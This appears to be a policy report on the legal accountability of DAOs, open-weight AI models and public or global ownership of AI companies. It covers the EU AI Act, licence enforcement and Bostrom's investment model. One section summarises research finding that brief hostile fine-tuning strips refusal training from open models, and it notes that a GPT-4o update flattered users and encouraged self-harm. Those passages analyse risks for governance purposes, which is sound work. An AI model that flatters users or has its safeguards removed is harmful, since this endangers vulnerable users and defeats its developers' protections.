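The CFTC asked for a judgment against the DAO as a group and did not pursue individual voters, but private plaintiffs have gone further. In November 2021 a thief stole about $55 million from users after tricking one of the project's developers with a phishing email. Some of those users sued, and in March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let their claim proceed against the founders and two investment firms on the theory that holders of governance tokens were partners in a business.

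*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended this idea in November 2024. Lido pools people's ether so they can earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, and it keeps a share. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and sued the DAO and four of its large investors, claiming the tokens were unregistered securities. Lido maintained that it did not legally exist. Judge Vince Chhabria held that, if Samuels's allegations were true, Lido DAO was a general partnership.

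A general partnership arises whenever two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never register it or intend to form one. Each partner is liable for all the debts of the business. If victims win $10 million from four partners and three have no money, the fourth must pay the whole sum. Chhabria let the case continue against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because Samuels had alleged little more than that it invested.

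The court ruled early in the case, before anyone had proved anything. If other courts follow the ruling, victims will have wealthy defendants to sue even when a project has no company behind it. But people who take part in governance will run a greater risk than people who only hold tokens. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had objected to this in the Ooki case, where the commission's settlement with the founders treated every voter as a member of the association, including those who voted for a harmless proposal or one to comply with the law.

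Discouraging voters also makes a DAO easier to capture. If holders of 40% of the tokens vote against a takeover, the attacker needs more than 40% to win. If fear of lawsuits reduces the opposing vote to 5%, slightly more than 5% is enough.

### Wyoming's legal forms for DAOs

Wyoming has tried to solve this problem by giving DAOs a legal form of their own. Since July 2021, a DAO has been able to register there as a limited liability company. A registered DAO must have an agent in the state who can receive court papers, and its members normally risk only what they have put in. As first passed, the law accepted a DAO managed by software only if somebody could still update its smart contracts, so Tornado Cash's pools would not have qualified.

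Few large projects wanted to be companies, so in 2024 Wyoming added another legal form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote. It may do business and pay people for their work, but cannot distribute profits as dividends. The token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges without a central operator, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

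These laws close the accountability gap, since a regulator has someone to contact and a victim has a treasury to claim from. Only the original 2021 rule about updates also deals with incapacitation. An association that has destroyed its keys can pay a fine but cannot obey an order to change the software. Registration is also voluntary, and people who set up a DAO to launder money are unlikely to register. For an AI project that wants to comply, though, the nonprofit form has an advantage over having no legal form, because members can vote without risking their savings.

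### Ownership without a company

Tornado Cash's developers gave up technical control of the pools, while Ooki's founders gave up their company and left control with the voters. That difference largely explains why the Treasury's sanction failed in court and the CFTC's case succeeded. The sanction required property, and nobody could own the pools. The CFTC needed only a group of people acting together. Removing the company also took away the limited liability that normally protects a firm's shareholders, so the San Diego and Lido rulings could leave Ooki's members worse off than if Bean and Kistner had kept the business.

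Tornado Cash also has a DAO. Under the reasoning in *Lido*, holders who lock up TORN to vote and collect relayers' fees would probably be easier to hold liable than the pools, because they share in the income of something that resembles a business. A court could make them pay and order them to close the register of relayers, but it could not make them stop the pools, for the same reason that the Treasury could not.

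### Tornado Cash, Ooki DAO and the five questions

| Question | Tornado Cash | Ooki DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | Nobody can change the pools. Voting TORN holders can change the register of relayers and other optional features. | Voting token holders, who took over the founders' administrator keys |
| Whom can a state order? | Users, relayers, block builders, and the companies that host websites or connect people to Ethereum | The DAO as an association, any voters it can identify, web hosts and domain registrars |
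| Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? | The developers, and perhaps TORN holders who vote and collect fees | The DAO, its founders and perhaps other active token holders |
| Does the penalty stop the conduct? | No, but transactions on Ethereum fell by about 72% after the sanctions. | It can close the website. The contracts carry on unless the holders of the keys stop them. |
| Can users leave or fork? | Yes. Anyone can copy the code, but a new pool gives little privacy until it has a crowd. | Yes, but a partner who leaves can still owe money for what the group did earlier. |

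## Open-weight models: enforcing law and licence terms after release

Tornado Cash's developers held a ceremony to give up control of their pools. An AI developer can give up control of a model by uploading its trained parameters, a very long list of numbers.

### Why nobody can take a released model back

If the models that the US government restricted in June 2026 had been open-weight, Anthropic could have complied with the government's letter within the hour, but everyone who had already downloaded the models would have kept using them. A state that nationalised the developer would get its staff, its computers and a copy of the model, but no control over the copies that thousands of people already had. The developer also couldn't raise the price of those copies or withdraw them from a competitor.

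This protection covers only the version already released, since the developer can choose not to release the next one. Kryś and colleagues also note that running an open model at scale takes specialised processors, usually in data centres, that most people cannot afford. A cloud company can therefore still refuse service, and a state can order it to. Small-scale use is harder to control. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, which no regulator of data centres would notice.

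Model weights cannot be recalled after release for the same reason they cannot be seized. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could delete its own page there, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

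### Which safeguards survive alteration

The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are and screen their requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete the screening software. The only safeguards left are those built into the model's parameters, which users can change by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples they choose.

Near the end of a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues found that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone this kind of training. Some researchers have designed methods to resist such tampering and report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples. But when other teams attacked these models, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

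Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because there is then no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back. Models trained without whole fields of science, such as the biology most relevant to weapons, have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In one project, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has done less to change a model's general tendencies, such as toxicity, or to remove knowledge of niche scientific topics. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

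Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is only a partial safeguard. A model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answer. Someone could also try to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, and a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the data might be harder than paying for the training, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

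Since none of this is dependable, developers need to find problems before release. They can start with a small group of testers, keep part of the model on their own servers for a while, or attack the model themselves. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of an open model

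The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even for free. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, criticises this definition because it may leave out models that a company is still testing internally. Open-weight models pose a further problem because the developer becomes a provider by releasing the model, and after release it can no longer correct it.

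The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Open models are exempt from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

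| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
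| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

A downloadable model qualifies as open only if its licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, and its developer publishes the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the guidelines, a licence fails this test if it allows only research use or requires companies with very many users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence has such a rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

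The authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that a foreign developer appoints in writing. The representative checks the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The authorities therefore have someone within their jurisdiction to contact, but neither the representative nor the developer can recall a released model.

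Developers of open models below the systemic-risk level don't have to appoint a representative in the EU, so they may have nobody there. Hu and Rong add that the exemptions assume an identifiable provider and don't account for developers who use pseudonyms. A model that many people train together, as on Bittensor, could also lack an identifiable provider.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

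The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began, so it does not get that extension. Amendments called the AI Omnibus have since postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

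The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself and require corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which would include many small open-model developers.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, five days before the Commission confirmed them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent testing and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published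 a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted and notes that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Developers of open models can satisfy the second set of requests as easily as anyone else, because they can write a summary without controlling copies of the model. They would struggle to answer the question about monitoring, since they cannot see how people use a model on their own machines.

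A European Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a closed model, this power resembles the one the US Commerce Department used in June. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the model's page and ask other hosts to do the same, but it cannot delete private copies. An order to withdraw or recall such a model would work best against European businesses that use it openly and want to stay within the law.

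The general public has little part in enforcement. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and people who work with a provider can report it anonymously.

### A model from Singapore, altered in Canada and used in the Netherlands

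In an invented case, a company in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it under a licence that allows any use. A Canadian firm fine-tunes the model to assess CVs and publishes the altered version under its own name. A Dutch staffing agency builds that version into a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks down older people.

The Singapore company is the model's provider. It must have a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but it doesn't need technical documentation or an EU representative. If it had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the model would have passed the systemic-risk threshold. The company would then have had to appoint a representative, notify the Commission, test the model, limit its risks and report serious incidents.

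The Canadian firm is also a provider only if it used enough computing power to modify the model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used in the original training, which here is 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model to read CVs takes far less, so the firm has no duties as a model provider. Above the threshold, it would become the provider of the altered version but would have to document only its own changes, for instance by summarising the data it added.

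The Dutch agency is responsible for the tool because it put the system into service under its own name, which makes it the system's provider as well as its user. The high-risk rules on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping will not apply to it until December 2027, but European law already forbids age discrimination in hiring. A rejected applicant can sue the agency without showing which of the three parties caused the bias. The agency could try to recover its losses from the Canadian firm, but open licences usually disclaim all warranties. It could also complain to the Commission about the Singapore company, but only for breaching that company's own duties, which do not include preventing bias in a hiring tool.

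Under the EU's revised product liability rules, someone injured by a product containing an open model can similarly claim from the manufacturer that built the model into the product, even if the model's developer gave it away non-commercially. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

If the Singapore company clearly bars its model from the EU, however, the Dutch agency would also count as the model's provider under the guidelines and would have to describe training data it had never seen. Meta has used this kind of restriction, withholding the licence for some Llama models from companies based in the EU.

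This division of responsibility works for a hiring tool because the agency is easy to find and wants to stay in business. It works badly when someone strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result under a pseudonym. At about $2 an hour, $50 rents a data-centre AI processor for 25 hours, enough for very roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modifier would need about 25,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold in this example. The threshold in the guidelines is based on the amount of computation used, although the danger depends on what the modifier changes in the model.

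Other laws cover some of the worst cases. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate such material. To enforce the ban, an authority still has to find whoever offers the system, and hosts such as Hugging Face struggle to identify banned models among the many they carry.

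### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can also set rules through its licence. Some licences, such as the MIT licence that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for R1, allow almost anything. Llama's licence includes a policy that forbids military use, among other things. The Responsible AI Licences also extend their restrictions to later recipients. Under the version the BLOOM project adopted in 2022, anyone who passes on the model or an altered copy must impose the same list of forbidden uses on the recipient.

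How far such a chain reaches depends on whether copyright protects the parameters. If it does, the owner can sue anyone who copies them without permission, including people who never agreed to the licence. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms may not be in breach.

The case for copyright in model weights is weak, at least in the United States, where copyright requires human creativity and neither effort nor expense can replace it. Engineers choose the training data and the model's design, but an automatic process sets the weights, and no engineer intends a particular weight to have a particular value. This weakens the reply that developers shape a model much as a photographer shapes a picture, since a photographer has a particular picture in mind. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley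 argued in 2024 that AI companies therefore have little besides contract law to support their terms. European law also protects databases, but that protection is for investment in collecting existing data and may not cover numbers that the training itself creates.

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction in an AI model's licence in a reported judgment. Developers have come closest to enforcement by going through intermediaries. After the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading it, and GitHub took the program down. This did not settle whether Meta owned a copyright in the model's parameters, because hosts usually act on such notices without waiting for a court to rule.

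In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. A few days later Meta waived the licence's ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors.

Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether one model descends from another, and marks that developers can hide in a model's parameters. They think such methods could help enforce licences. The methods could give a developer better evidence if it sued, but a court would still need a legal basis for holding the copier to the terms.

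### The television buyer who sued Vizio

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), an American nonprofit, is testing whether someone other than the owner of ordinary software can enforce its licence. In 2018 it bought a Vizio smart television that ran on Linux. Linux's licence, the GNU General Public License version 2, lets companies use the code in their products if they offer buyers the source code, the readable version that programmers can alter. SFC wanted to write software for the television that did not track viewers. It asked Vizio for the source code, found the answers inadequate and sued in California in October 2021. According to PPC Land, Vizio tried and failed six times to supply the code.

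Copyright holders brought all the earlier American cases over this licence, according to DLA Piper (2026), but SFC sued as a buyer. It mainly argues that the licence is a contract between Vizio and the programmers who wrote the software, and that buyers can enforce it as third-party beneficiaries, the people a contract is meant to benefit. Vizio replied that federal copyright law ruled out such a claim. The court rejected that defence in December 2023, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

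SFC also claims that Vizio made it a direct promise. A menu on the television offered the source code on request, and SFC says an employee accepted the offer through customer support. SFC's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported in early December that Judge Sandy Leal was inclined to hold that Vizio owed SFC the code. Her final ruling in February 2026 left both claims to a jury. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, she found disputed facts about what the licence was meant to do and who had asked Vizio for the code and when.

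Vizio won a narrower point in between, when Leal held that the licence does not oblige a manufacturer to let buyers reinstall altered software or to keep the device working afterwards. SFC replied that it had never argued that devices must keep working. But under this ruling a successful buyer might gain little, because a company could hand over the code and still prevent the television from running altered versions.

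The jury trial has been delayed repeatedly. The court cancelled a January date because an older case overran (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The next date was 10 August. In early December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the case as ongoing and gave the trial date only as "late 2026".

A victory for SFC would be of limited help to AI victims. The Linux licence makes a promise to people who receive the software, so a buyer can plausibly argue that the promise was meant for buyers. But a ban on making fake sexual images protects the person pictured, who may never have used the model. She would have to persuade a court that the developer and the user meant their contract to benefit her. A developer could make this easier by stating in the licence that victims may enforce it, but they could still enforce it only against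 someone who had accepted the licence and could be found.

### When many enforcers help and when they wait for each other

Allowing recipients to sue adds many possible enforcers, which helps if each has their own reason to act. If 50 recipients each have an independent 5% chance of suing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. They can sue even if the copyright owner stays silent because it likes the company or has sold it something else.

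The result reverses when one lawsuit would benefit everybody equally. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that ending a breach is worth 10 to each possible enforcer and that suing costs 3. A single enforcer would sue, for a gain of 7. With several, each would prefer somebody else to pay. If all of them reason alike, each stays out with a probability *q* that makes suing and waiting equally attractive:

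10 − 3 = 10 × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)), so *q*^(*n* − 1) = 0.3.

The chance that nobody sues, *q*^*n*, is 9% with two enforcers, 26% with ten and almost 30% with a hundred. If suing cost more than 10, nobody would sue, however many enforcers had the right to.

One enforcer with unusual motives may be enough. Donors pay SFC to defend open-source licences, so a case that would waste an ordinary television owner's money is worthwhile for SFC. A right for recipients to sue is therefore most useful where such an organisation exists, or where the winner gets something valuable, such as the source code or repayment of its legal costs. Wide rights to sue also carry risks, since AFRINIC's experience with Cloud Innovation shows how much damage one determined litigant can do, and a rival could use licence claims to harass a small developer.

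Most AI licences have the opposite weakness. The developer is often the only party that could enforce the terms, and it gains little by suing someone who misuses a model it gave away. A lawsuit would cost money, advertise the misuse and risk a ruling that copyright does not protect the parameters. Public enforcement can also fail because several authorities share the work. In the Dutch example, the AI Office supervises the Singapore company and a national authority supervises the agency, but neither has a clear duty to examine what the Canadian firm changed.

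### Open-weight models and the five questions

1. Who can change the rules? Whoever holds a copy can change how that copy behaves. The developer can set new terms only for later versions.
2. Whom can a state order? The developer, its EU representative if it has one, hosts, cloud companies and businesses that use the model.
3. Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? The developer for its own duties, and the business that deploys the model for most harm to customers or job applicants. Modifiers often escape because they are anonymous or fall below the EU's threshold.
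4. Does the penalty stop the conduct? It can stop a business that operates openly. Private copies keep working.
5. Can users leave or fork? Yes, and no developer or government can prevent them once they have a copy. A licence may forbid some uses of a fork, but its legal force is doubtful.

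## Open global investment: spreading shares across countries to deter nationalisation

The most capable AI models stay on their developers' servers, so a state that took over a developer would get its models, whereas no state can seize an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed protecting AI companies through "open global investment", which means spreading their shares among investors around the world so that a government that seized a company would make many powerful enemies. A year later, President Trump and one of his most left-wing opponents were both talking about getting shares in AI companies for the American public.

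### The 2026 push for public stakes

The most ambitious plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published in June 2026. It would put a one-time tax, payable only in new shares, on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Later share issues would trigger the same tax, so they could not dilute the government's half.

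The bill counts chips, data centres and advanced robots as AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that Nvidia, Dell and Tesla would therefore have to pay too, and that companies with other lines of business would have to spin off their AI divisions.

A commission of seven would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists that congressional leaders drew up, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The directors the commission put on a company's board could place worker welfare or public safety ahead of the other shareholders' interests, whatever the company's charter said. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. It would also usually win board elections, because the other half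 would belong to many holders who seldom all agree. The tax applies to every class of share, so at Anthropic, where a single Class T share elects most of the board, the Treasury would apparently receive a second Class T share.

Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Paying out 5% a year would provide about $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. Mollenkamp thought the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control (*Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

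OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wanted each leading American AI company to give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so its 5% was worth about $43 billion. The talks were "conceptual", and a deal might need an act of Congress. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* adds that Altman first raised it with the administration in 2025. Around the start of October 2026, TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such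 talks.

The government already owns parts of many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, since Trump's second term began. They cost about $30 billion, and analysts say many rest on untested legal authority. The largest gave the government 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. The government also has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* describes as giving it unusual power over the company's operations.

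Tech Policy Press concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, using a broad definition that does not require a seizure. That is a fair description of the trend, but a small stake without votes on the board gives a state neither ownership nor effective control. The export-control order of June 2026 involved no shares, yet it gave the US government more power over Anthropic than a 9.9% stake gives it over Intel.

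### Whether the public should own AI companies

*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises a case for nationalisation by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett. States control nuclear technology because it can power a city or destroy one, and advanced AI might similarly help somebody design a lethal pathogen. A handful of firms supplying systems that whole economies depend on will also gain political power. Finally, publicly funded research and the writing of millions of people made the models possible, so the public deserves some of the profit.

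The argument about power is the strongest of these. Governments could share out the profit through ordinary taxes. But a director can ask to see almost anything and object before a release, while a regulator sees mainly what the company discloses.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if a new safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100, which would give politicians a reason not to pass the rule.

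Tech Policy Press regards this conflict as the main danger of public stakes. It recommends a fund independent of the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended. Such a fund would have less influence over regulators, but it would also lose the say in company decisions that Sanders wants the shares to provide. His bill also limits that say by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct, which might stop it from making all the companies delay a dangerous product together.

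Opponents of public ownership also worry about competition. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing) would let officials decide which firms and products deserve support. Reason gives the example of Facebook, which some politicians wanted to treat as a public utility. The share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022, but it might have stayed dominant if a government had locked in its position.

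Khanna adds that nobody can restrict access to AI as they can to uranium, because the knowledge and many of the models are already on millions of laptops. He concedes that the case for nationalisation is strongest for the most advanced models. Companies still keep those models on their own servers, so his point about laptops applies least to them. His other objection, that a government would probably build them more slowly and less well, is harder to answer.

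### Bostrom's model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a five-element model in which private companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people.

1. The companies encourage people, funds and governments in many countries to buy their shares.
2. Governments and companies reduce the risk of expropriation, in which a state takes property from its owners.
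3. The companies strengthen their internal governance, for instance with boards that meet more often and have their own resources for oversight.
4. The companies work under government rules for responsible AI development, or in partnership with a government.
5. Countries add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

In the version with a single company, the US government would subsidise "AGI Corp", hold back its competitors and let it buy them without antitrust action. The company could then pause to test its safeguards without a rival overtaking it. The version with several companies is closer to the present situation. Customers would benefit from competition, but if one company refused to sell something harmful, another might sell it instead. Bostrom does not choose between the two.

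Foreign investors, including those from rival powers, could buy shares up to a high limit, such as 20% of the company per country. Shares could come in three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Bostrom gives these numbers only as illustrations, and he would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread. But if 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes, so foreign investors could own most of the company and still have little control over it.

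Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American government project. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be 0.96, because about 4% of humanity would own everything. The gap is small, and the comparison depends on people owning AGI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Ownership could be more concentrated at a company whose founders kept large holdings.

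### Making a seizure difficult

The simplest protection is a pledge by American leaders not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, preferably written into laws and treaties. But a later Congress can repeal a law, and Sanders's bill would impose the kind of tax the pledge is meant to exclude.

Other protections move assets out of the government's reach. Oil and mining companies that operate under unstable governments often hold assets through foreign subsidiaries, and an AGI company could do the same with its patents and code. It could also put data centres and copies of its models in several countries, so that the US would not get everything if it seized the headquarters. But the host countries could seize the data centres themselves, so the company would have to trust more governments.

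Bostrom suggests giving some of these countries remote off switches. Each would have a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed at least four messages, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent, but no fewer could. As with the five trustees in the first section, the threshold limits the damage one captured member can do. The switches would protect against the US only if American officials with physical access to the buildings could not remove them.

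The last protection is investors' self-interest. Rich and well-connected people who own shares will lobby against a seizure, in the US and abroad. Companies that build power plants or mines in risky countries take prominent local families as partners for the same reason.

### What a state gains and loses by seizing a company

The effect of foreign shareholding is not straightforward. Suppose a state seizes a $1 trillion company based there without paying, and the company loses 30% of its value because researchers resign and foreign customers leave. The country as a whole gains nothing from the shares the state takes from its own citizens, since that wealth was already in the country.

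Leaving retaliation aside, foreign ownership makes seizing a company more attractive to its home country. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion before the seizure and $700 billion after it. If foreigners owned 10%, the country's citizens held $900 billion in shares, so the country loses $200 billion when its state takes the company. If foreigners owned 50%, its citizens held $500 billion, so the country gains $200 billion.

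The model therefore depends on how other governments and investors respond to nationalisation. Governments may impose tariffs or seize the company's assets abroad, and investors may charge the state more to borrow. The table shows the result if these responses cost the country either 50 cents or $1.50 for every dollar it took from foreigners.

| Billions of dollars | 10% held abroad | 50% held abroad |
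|---|---|---|
| Shares taken from foreigners | +100 | +500 |
| Value destroyed by the seizure | −300 | −300 |
| Net result if retaliation costs $0.50 per dollar | −250 | −50 |
| Net result if retaliation costs $1.50 per dollar | −350 | −550 |

A government that seizes the company gains a net *V*(*f* − *d* − *rf*), where *V* is the company's value, *f* the foreign share, *d* the fraction of value the seizure destroys and *r* the cost of retaliation per dollar taken. A larger foreign share deters seizure only if *r* is above 1.

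A government would probably seize an AGI company more for power than for money. Suppose it values sole control at $400 billion, and retaliation costs it $1.50 for every dollar it takes from foreign shareholders. Seizure would leave it $50 billion ahead if foreigners held 10% of the company, but $150 billion behind if they held 50%, so the larger foreign stake would deter it. If retaliation cost only 50 cents per dollar, seizure would pay in both cases. If the government valued sole control at $1 trillion, neither stake would deter it at either rate of retaliation. Bostrom himself expects AGI to become a tempting political target.

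The higher cost is plausible for the US. Its national debt is well over $30 trillion, so an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest would eventually cost it more than $30 billion a year. But retaliation also hurts the countries that carry it out. With a limit of 20% per country, a 50% foreign holding would be split among at least three countries, and each might wait for the others to act, like the licence enforcers in the volunteer's dilemma.

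Foreign shareholders also can't vote in American elections. American investors will fight a seizure at home, but the amount they stand to lose in a $1 trillion company falls from $900 billion to $500 billion if foreign ownership rises from 10% to 50%. Selling more shares abroad therefore gains the company allies in foreign governments but leaves fewer American voters with a reason to oppose a seizure.

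The US constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If it paid the full market price, foreign investors would have much less reason to demand retaliation, and the government would still get the models.

### Orders that shareholders cannot block

Bostrom's model leaves the home state's regulatory powers in place. The US could forbid AGI Corp from selling a product, halt its work on more advanced models until it met safety standards, and vet its technical staff. The company would still have an address and assets, so regulators could fine it and victims could sue. Other governments could keep it out of their markets if it broke their rules.

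So spreading shares across countries protects ownership of the company much better than it protects the company's independence. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have worked just as well if foreigners had owned half the company, and it would have barred those shareholders from using the company's models.

American weapons makers show how much control a government can have over companies without owning shares. The US government usually has no stake in companies such as Lockheed Martin, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance and places its own staff at their sites. The Defense Production Act lets it require them to prioritise its orders. It can also block or restrict foreign investors, which conflicts with inviting rival powers to buy up to 20%. Bostrom accepts that investors from some countries would need special waivers.

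He describes the result as a kind of dual veto, in which a dangerous product needs the agreement of both the company and the government. This is an advantage over a project that one government runs alone. But the company's veto is weaker than the government's, because emergency laws can oblige the company to supply what officials want.

Investors who deter a seizure may also deter regulation. A six-month halt for safety tests and a punitive tax both lower the share price, so a senator or foreign minister who owns shares has a reason to oppose both. Bostrom wants influential investors to resist confiscation, but they will decide for themselves what counts as confiscation. The more widely the company spreads its shares among powerful people, the harder it may be to pass or enforce the safety rules that his fourth element relies on.

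### Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

The main alternatives would put governments in charge of building AGI. They are named after the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the European physics laboratory; and Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that such a project could use so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, which would resemble nationalisation even if the companies kept their owners. The government would then be both operator and regulator. Only a few members of Congress knew of the original Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president.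 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes companies as less secure than states, but warns that other countries may fear a national project's AI would be used against them.

A CERN for AGI would answer to several governments, so no single government could use it however it liked. Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with an international staff, or move as fast as a company. Enforcing rules against it could also be difficult. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a victim might find it easier to sue a company.

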